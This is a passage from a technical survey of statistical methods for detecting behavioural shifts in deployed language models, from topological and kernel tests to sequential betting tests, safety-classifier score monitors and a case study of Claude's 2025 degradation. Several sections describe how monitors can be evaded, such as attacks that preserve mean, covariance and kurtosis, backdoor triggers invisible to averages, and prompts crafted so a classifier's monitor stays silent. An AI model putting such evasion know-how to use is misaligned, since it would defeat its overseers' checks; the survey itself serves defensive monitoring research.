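Minder and colleagues found that broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces a chat model leaves little or no readable trace, although it changes a model's behaviour considerably. One possible reason is that it changes activations differently for different texts. If half the activation differences are v and half are −v, their average is zero at any sample size.

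Even narrow fine-tuning becomes hard to read when the training data contain other material. Minder and colleagues mixed web text into 40,000 documents of invented facts. Adding a tenth as much web text weakened the traces considerably, and in one model, Llama 3.2 1B, it removed them almost entirely. With equal amounts of web text and invented facts, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. The models also learned the invented facts less well, but except in Llama this loss was much smaller than the loss of readability. These results cover only what an agent could read from the averages, and a statistical test might still find that the average was not zero.

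A model with a hidden trigger behaves differently only after a certain phrase. On web texts without that phrase, its activations may be almost the same before and after fine-tuning, and averaging over more of these texts does not help.

A monitor for a single trait also misses any shift perpendicular to that trait's direction. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* that methods based on linear directions overlook the nonlinear geometry of activations. They instead use persistent homology to describe the shape of the whole cloud of activations.

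### Shape without a change of centre

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) uses persistent homology to follow activations during fine-tuning. The paper's version of the method connects two points when they are at most ε apart and records how the points join up as ε increases from zero.

At first every point is a separate component. For points at 0, 1, 3 and 10 on a line, components merge at ε = 1, 2 and 7, and the large last value shows a wide gap between the first three points and the fourth. The summary called H0 consists of these merging distances, while H1 records loops. Points around a ring form a closed loop once ε reaches the gaps between neighbours, and the loop disappears when ε is large enough for connections to fill the hole. A feature's persistence is the range of ε over which it exists.

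A shift can change these values without moving the centroid, which is the average of all points. If a tight group at 0 splits into equal groups at −1 and 1, the centroid stays at 0, but the last merge now happens at about 2.

In *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, Yang tested eight topological measures and six conventional ones on two datasets and two embedding models. When the points were rearranged without moving their centroid, a Wasserstein distance between H0 summaries reached an AUC of 0.858, and the best conventional method, a Gaussian kernel MMD, reached 0.782. If the statistics were normal with equal variance, the two methods would detect about 45% and 29% of such shifts at a 5% false-positive rate. Conventional methods did better when the mix of subtopics changed, and no method did more than moderately well on changes of style.

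*How fine a change can moments see?* (Kaleche, 2026) reports a less favourable result for topology with windows of 200 embeddings. The simulated attack made the embeddings less diverse, then stretched and moved them to restore their original mean and covariance matrix exactly. Kaleche set each alarm threshold on 2,000 unchanged windows and tested it on 200 attacked ones.

| Statistic | Detected at 5% false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms | Milliseconds per window |
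|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence, first landscape | 6% | 0% | 4.64 |
| Persistence, total | 94% | 75% | 4.64 |
| Distances to nearest neighbours | 78% | 64% | 0.46 |
| Kurtosis | 100% | 100% | 0.04 |
| KS test on distances from the mean | 100% | 100% | 0.15 |
| Gaussian kernel MMD, matched bandwidth | 100% | 100% | 1.01 |

*Windows of 200 embeddings, reduced from 1,024 coordinates to nine, from Kaleche.*

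The two persistence rows are computed from the same features. The first landscape keeps only the most prominent feature at each scale, while total persistence sums the persistence of all of them. Someone who tried only the first landscape would have concluded that persistent homology does not work here.

Kurtosis, the simplest of the successful statistics, is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, after rescaling the data by the covariance matrix. For normal data in nine dimensions it equals 99, with a standard deviation of about 2 between windows of 200 points, so a 10% change is about five standard deviations. Kaleche estimates the intrinsic dimension of these embeddings at 7 to 9. At eight dimensions and 200 points, by contrast, the Wasserstein rate gives an error of about half the width of the data.

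### Choosing the scale

The kernel test's success depended on its bandwidth. With the bandwidth set to the median distance, as is usual, the test had an AUC of only 0.60 against Kaleche's attack, but at a quarter of the median or less, the AUC was 1.00. The choice of bandwidth may also partly explain why Yang ranked H0 above MMD.

In further tests, Kaleche replaced a small part of each window with a compact group of points and searched for the best bandwidth. Over 26 runs, the best bandwidth had a median of 1.12 times the group's radius and ranged from 0.65 to 4.07 times the radius. Some runs had a second peak at a bandwidth near the typical distance between points. An operator who does not know the size of the expected change can therefore try several bandwidths and correct for the number of tests.

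Kaleche also shows why looking at a few moments cannot be enough for every change. Scale the data to lie between −1 and 1. To certify a feature of radius ε that contains a fraction f of the points, a test based on polynomials needs a degree of at least

log(1/f)/(2ε).

For a radius of 0.1 and 1% of the points, the minimum degree is 23. The mean has degree 1, the covariance matrix 2 and kurtosis 4. The bound applies only to polynomial tests, so a kernel test can do better. Even a polynomial test of the minimum degree may not be enough. Kaleche constructs a ring whose moments up to the fourth equal those of a filled disk.

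In another experiment, an algorithm altered the points while leaving the mean, covariance matrix, nearest-neighbour distances and kurtosis almost unchanged. The AUC of kurtosis then fell to 0.61 and the first persistence landscape reached only 0.60, but the kernel test with a matched bandwidth still reached 1.00. When Kaleche included the kernel statistic in the algorithm's objective, the algorithm failed to evade it and also changed the covariance matrix. Kaleche tested one algorithm with one computing budget, so a stronger one might succeed.

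### Comparing answers by their similarity

Embeddings can also show whether altering the prompt changes a model's answers. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) reduces each pair of answers to one number, the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

1. Draw k answers to the original prompt and k to the altered one.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of original answers, and of every original answer with every new one.
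3. Measure how much these two sets of similarities differ.
4. Shuffle the 2k answers between the prompts and repeat steps 2 and 3 to get a p-value.

With k = 20, there are 190 similarities in the first set and 400 in the second, but only 40 independent answers, so step 4 shuffles the answers and not the similarities.

Rauba and colleagues let the user choose k, the number of answers sampled per prompt, because the right number depends on the effect to be detected. In their approximation, k is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, as in the one-dimensional case. Testing eight alterations of a prompt with a Bonferroni correction takes about 63% more answers per prompt than testing one.

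In one experiment, researchers asked models a healthcare question and told them to act in different roles. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight tests with medical roles showed a significant change, while five of the eight with other roles, such as a comedian or a child, did. Seven smaller models showed no such pattern, with significant changes in seven of 28 tests with medical roles and six of 28 with other roles.

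The measured difference is above zero even when nothing has changed, as with the plug-in Wasserstein distance, so the p-value is a better guide than the size of the difference alone. GPT-4's value of 0.22 for "doctor" was not significant, while its value of 0.28 for "NeurIPS reviewer" was significant.

Reducing answers to similarities can also make the test miss a change, because it never compares the new answers with each other. Suppose a model used to give answers A and B equally often, with a similarity of 0 between them, and now always gives A. Two original answers agree half the time, and so do an original answer and a new one. The expected difference between the two sets of similarities is therefore zero, and at the 5% level the test detects the change only about a quarter of the time, however many answers are collected. MMD would detect this change easily, because it includes the similarity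 among the new answers, which has risen to 1.

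## Continuous monitoring of a deployed model

The tests so far compare two samples once. A deployed model produces outputs continuously, and every hour, or even after every output, its operator wants to know whether the model has changed.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose an operator tests each hour's outputs for shift at the 5% level. If nothing changes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%, and over a week a false alarm is almost certain.

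Pooling all outputs since launch and retesting after each new batch still inflates the false alarm rate. With ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it approaches 100% if the operator never stops testing.

A Bonferroni correction for a year of hourly tests lowers the significance level of each test to 0.0000057. To keep the same power, each hour's sample then has to be about 3.7 times as large. The operator also has to fix the number of tests in advance. And because each test uses only that hour's outputs, a change too small for one test to detect can go unnoticed for months. The hourly API survey described earlier limited false alarms by looking only for large changes.

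### Testing by betting

A sequential test accumulates evidence and stays valid no matter when the operator checks it. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses one that measures evidence as a gambler's winnings.

In the earlier example of the safety filter that flags 10% of the reference model's outputs, a bettor starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, the bettor draws one output from the reference model and one from the deployed model, and the wealth changes as follows.

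- If the filter flags only the deployed model's output, multiply the wealth by 1.4.
- If it flags only the reference output, multiply the wealth by 0.6.
- Otherwise, leave the wealth as it is.

If the models are the same, the first two results are equally likely. The average multiplier is then 1, and so is the average wealth after any number of rounds. Because the game is fair, a bettor who stops on reaching 20 can't end up with more than 1 on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. Ville's inequality generalizes this result. If nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system, however often they check.

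If the deployed model's flagged share rises to 30%, the log of the wealth grows by an average of 0.055 per round, and the wealth reaches 20 after a little under 60 rounds. A one-sided test with a fixed sample size would need about 47 outputs per sample for 80% power, but the operator could use it only once.

### Detection delay

The detection delay is the number of outputs, or the time, between a change and the alarm. A stricter limit on false alarms lengthens it, but only logarithmically. For a normally distributed score whose average moves by δ standard deviations, a bettor who knows δ needs about

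4 log(1/α) / δ²

rounds. For δ = 0.2 and α = 5%, this is 300 rounds, close to the 309 outputs per sample of a one-sided fixed-size test. Reducing α to 0.1% makes the delay 2.3 times as long.

The delay also depends on when the change happens. In the safety-filter example, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth falls by 0.016 per round while nothing changes. If the change comes after 1,000 rounds, the bettor first has to win back those losses, and the delay grows from under 60 rounds to about 340.

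The usual remedy is to reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which is a version of the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method. With endless resets, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the guarantee limits how often false alarms happen. With an alarm threshold of h, the average time to a false alarm is at least h rounds. At one round per minute, a threshold of 10,000 gives at most about one false alarm a week on average, and the detection delay in the example is about 170 rounds at this threshold.

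### Auditing toxicity and translation

Richter and colleagues replace the fixed stakes with a small neural network, φ, that learns how to bet. In each round, the reference model and the current model answer the same prompt. A scoring program gives their answers the scores b and b′, between 0 and 1, and the wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^t.

Here t is a tolerance for small differences. The network's values stay between −½ and ½, so the wealth never becomes negative. The network trains only on earlier rounds, because a bettor who had already seen the result could always win.

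The distance between the two models is the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network can produce. If this distance is at most t, the average multiplier is at most (1 + t)/e^t, which is never above 1, so Ville's inequality still holds. Tolerance requires far fewer extra samples here than in the high-dimensional tests described earlier, because the scores are single numbers, but it still lengthens the detection delay. In the safety-filter example, a tolerance of 0.02 raises the delay to about 90 rounds, and a tolerance of 0.05 raises it to about 600.

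The test also misses some changes that exceed the tolerance. If φ is at most 0.2 in the example, the distance between the models is 0.08, but the logarithm of the wealth grows by only 0.055 per round before the tolerance is subtracted. With a tolerance of 0.06, the wealth therefore shrinks even though the models are too far apart. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects every change beyond the tolerance, but their proof assumes that the wealth grows fast enough, which excludes such cases.

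Their main experiment measured toxicity. They fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each. For the Llama versions closest to the original, the test with no tolerance detected the change in almost 80% of runs with up to 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions further from the original. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for up to 4,000 prompts.

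The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of harmless tasks. They set the tolerance to 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and itself with different sampling settings. All five fine-tuned models exceeded it, and the test detected each one in all 24 runs of 4,000 prompts. The model trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences was the most toxic of the five, and more toxic than a version of Llama 3 deliberately trained to refuse less. With larger tolerances, one model that should have passed failed in three of 24 runs at two settings. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce three or more failures in 24 runs about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a fault in the test.

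A second experiment compared the translations of Llama 3 with those of Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. Llama 3 averaged 0.17 on a standard measure of translation quality, and Aya averaged 0.30. The tolerance was the distance between Llama 3 with worked examples in the prompt and Llama 3 without them. The test detected the difference between the two models after only 100 samples in nearly all of 32 runs.

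The test needs a program that can score the behaviour in question, which may not exist for behaviour such as deception. Richter and colleagues also note that the test is not designed to find backdoors, such as the hidden triggers described earlier.

### Watching a safety classifier's scores

This kind of audit needs continued access to the reference model. A less demanding monitor stores some old scores and compares new ones with them. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested such a monitor on four classifiers that estimate how likely a prompt is to be harmful.

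1. Store the first 100 scores as the reference.
2. After each new prompt, compute the KS statistic between the reference and the latest 100 scores.
3. Raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, run the monitor on 50 harmless streams, note the highest value in each, and take the 97th percentile of those values.

Step 3 accounts for repeated testing because it uses the highest value in a whole stream. The resulting limit on false alarms applies only to streams of about the same length.

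Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks. Leong ran 800 streams, half with windows of 100 scores and half with windows of 200. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every stream, but Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change produced no alarm. By this standard, the monitor detected 86.8% of the changes. The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one.

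The false-alarm rate per unchanged stream of 500 prompts ranged from 2.0% for one classifier to 9.5% for another. These figures may underestimate the true rates, because the streams used to set the thresholds overlapped with those used to test them. At these rates, a service that receives 10,000 prompts a day would have a 33% to 86% chance of at least one false alarm each day, if each block of 500 behaved like a separate stream.

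The window largely explains the delay. If every new prompt scores higher than every harmless one, each new prompt raises the KS statistic by about 0.01. In one of Leong's experiments the threshold was 0.292, which the statistic would reach after about 30 prompts. Changes that moved the scores less took longer to detect. With Llama Guard, for example, it took 94 prompts on average to detect a shift to harmful requests rewritten in Singlish.

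These changes are easy to detect because mostly harmful prompts replace harmless ones all at once. If only a few prompts change, the window never contains enough of them to detect the shift. Leong simulated this case with a CUSUM detector and an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which both accumulate small deviations over a long time.

| Detector | Smallest share of changed prompts detected in 80% of streams | Delay at that share | Delay at a 12% share |
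|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 | 1,421 |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 | 88 |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 | 97 |

*Delays in prompts, from Leong. At a 12% share, the KS monitor detected the change in only 55% of streams.*

CUSUM takes 10.6 times as long to detect a change at 4% as at 12%, close to the factor of nine that the 1/f² law predicts. The comparison somewhat favours CUSUM and EWMA, because every detector started when the change did.

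Ordinary variation in traffic can cause more false alarms than chance does. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold using the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. CUSUM's false-alarm rate on mixed traffic was near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong could not explain the difference.

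Leong recommends updating the reference regularly to account for slow, harmless drift. But a harmful change that is slow enough also becomes part of the reference before the monitor detects it.

A score monitor also fails when an attack makes harmful prompts score like harmless ones. Leong streamed 22 prompts that an algorithm had altered to evade one of the classifiers. That classifier's monitor raised no valid alarm in 38 of 40 runs.

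### The reference is a sample too

Leong also tried a betting test, which compared each new score with the average of 500 stored ones. Given the same 500 scores as a reference, the KS monitor had an average delay of 27.5 prompts, compared with 35.7 for the betting test. In an earlier version of the paper, Leong had claimed that the betting test was better at detecting changes that affected a small share of prompts, but withdrew the claim after discovering that the KS monitor had used only 100 reference scores. When 30% of prompts changed, the KS monitor detected the change in four of ten streams with 100 reference scores and in all ten with 500.

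A stored reference also weakens a betting test's guarantee against false alarms. Ville's inequality requires the true average, and a sample average is always slightly wrong. In Leong's simulations, the false-alarm rate over 500 prompts was at most 0.8% with the true average and up to 4.5% with an average estimated from 500 scores. The error in the estimate doesn't shrink as new prompts arrive, so bets that adapt to its direction can eventually trigger an alarm even though nothing has changed. Richter and colleagues avoid this by drawing a fresh reference answer in every round.

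### How small changes look in token entropy

A monitor that receives token probabilities can track their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues measured how much entropy changes when a model makes up an answer (*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, 2026). They collected 500 answers from each of ten models on each of eight question sets, and had another model label each answer as faithful or hallucinated.

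The KS distance between the token entropies of faithful and hallucinated answers had a median of 0.100 over the 80 combinations, and half of the values lay between 0.059 and 0.130. When all the tokens from each kind of answer were pooled, the difference was significant in 72 of the 80. A single answer has far fewer tokens, so most real changes would be hard to detect in it. The following figures are for one answer compared with a fully known reference, using the standard KS threshold and treating tokens as independent.

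| Tokens | Distance 0.059 | Distance 0.100 | Distance 0.130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | under 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 128 | 8% | 33% | 59% |
| 256 | 20% | 69% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Approximate power at a level of 5%, if the largest gap is near the middle of the distribution.*

Villani and colleagues limited answers to 128 or 256 tokens. At those lengths, a typical hallucination has between a one-third and two-thirds chance of detection. They note that the KS test can perform poorly on short answers and propose a score that combines the average and highest entropy in an answer. On the eight question sets, this score had an AUC of 0.57 to 0.79 for Llama 3 8B. These values may be slightly too high, because the same answers also served as the reference.

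An operator can pool tokens from many answers, but the unaffected answers dilute the shift. If a fault makes an additional 10% of answers hallucinated, a distance of 0.100 between the token distributions of hallucinated and other answers becomes a shift of only 0.010 in the pooled tokens. The number of tokens needed for 80% power then rises from about 320 to 32,000.

### Outputs that depend on each other

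All these figures overstate the evidence if successive values are correlated, as token entropies in one answer may be. Villani and colleagues assume independence and expect it to hold approximately. Suppose that neighbouring values have a correlation of ρ, which falls to ρ² two steps apart, ρ³ three steps apart, and so on. For estimating an average, n values then hold about as much information as

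n (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 1,000 tokens are worth about 333.

The smaller effective sample reduces power, and ignoring the correlation also causes too many false alarms. With ρ = 0.5, the variance of an average is three times what the usual formula gives, so a test at a nominal level of 5% raises a false alarm 26% of the time. An ordinary permutation test has the same problem, because shuffling individual values destroys their correlation and makes the shuffled averages vary too little. Shuffling whole conversations avoids this if the conversations are independent. Leong suggests keeping only some of the prompts in each user session, which may reduce the correlation but does not guarantee independence.

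Dependence between samples is less of a problem for an auditor who chooses the prompts than for a monitor of real traffic, which has to use whatever users send. In Richter and colleagues' audit, each round can use a new, randomly drawn prompt, so the rounds are independent unless the system remembers earlier requests.

Correlation also affects the convergence of Wasserstein distances. Feng-Yu Wang (2026), in *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures of Markov Processes*, considers processes whose next state depends only on the current one. For a point moving randomly on a smooth, bounded d-dimensional surface, the ordinary Wasserstein distance between the distribution of its positions up to time T and its long-run distribution falls as T^(−1/(d−2)) when d is at least 5. In 20 dimensions, halving this distance therefore takes 2^18 (about 260,000)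 times as long.

Wang proves that for samples from a Markov process, the sliced distance converges at a rate that does not depend on the dimension, even in infinitely many dimensions. This was already easy to show for independent samples, since each projection is a one-dimensional sample. The projection of a Markov process is generally not a Markov process, so the proof needed a different approach. The result suggests that sliced distances can avoid the curse of dimensionality even when samples are correlated. However, a small shift in one direction still barely changes the sliced distance.

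### The degraded Claude responses of 2025

The faults that Anthropic described in its postmortem show how long a real change can last without a sensitive monitor. The routing fault began on August 5, 2025. Anthropic deployed a fix 30 days later, on September 4, and it reached the last platform, Amazon Bedrock, on September 18. The fault that corrupted token generation began on August 25 and lasted until September 2 for Claude Sonnet 4. It ended sooner for Claude Opus 4.1, after 56.5 hours according to a notice quoted by Willison, because Anthropic reversed the update that had caused it. The compiler fault also began in late August, and Anthropic removed it from one model on September 4 and from another on September 12. On September 12, Anthropic also reported in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found all the causes.

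About 30% of the people who used the programming tool Claude Code during the routing fault had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests affected peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own service but never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock. By the 1/f² law, a test would have needed about 7,900 times as many requests to detect the fault on Bedrock as on Anthropic's service at the peak.

A continuous monitor would probably not have caught the fault in its first weeks. Suppose, as before, that misrouting lowered a quality score by half a standard deviation, and that Anthropic had scored 10,000 requests a day against fresh reference answers. The betting formula then gives a detection delay of about 75 days at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8% and about four and a half hours at the peak rate. The monitor could have raised an alarm soon after August 29, when a load-balancing change began sending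 many more requests to the wrong servers. User complaints jumped that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change, which seemed routine.

Before releasing a change, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some outputs by hand and tries the change on a small group of users. Its postmortem gives several reasons why these checks were not enough. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can still succeed after a corrupted step, leaving the benchmark score unchanged. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, where routing faults can show up.

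Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints, in spring 2026, to three changes in Claude Code. Again, the first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation, and internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems.

One of the three changes was an instruction to keep answers short. It passed several weeks of testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. If that means the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, detecting the drop with 80% power takes about 2,900 independent tasks per version. Another change had a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. An evaluation that runs its tasks without such a break would never trigger this bug, no matter how many tasks it contained.
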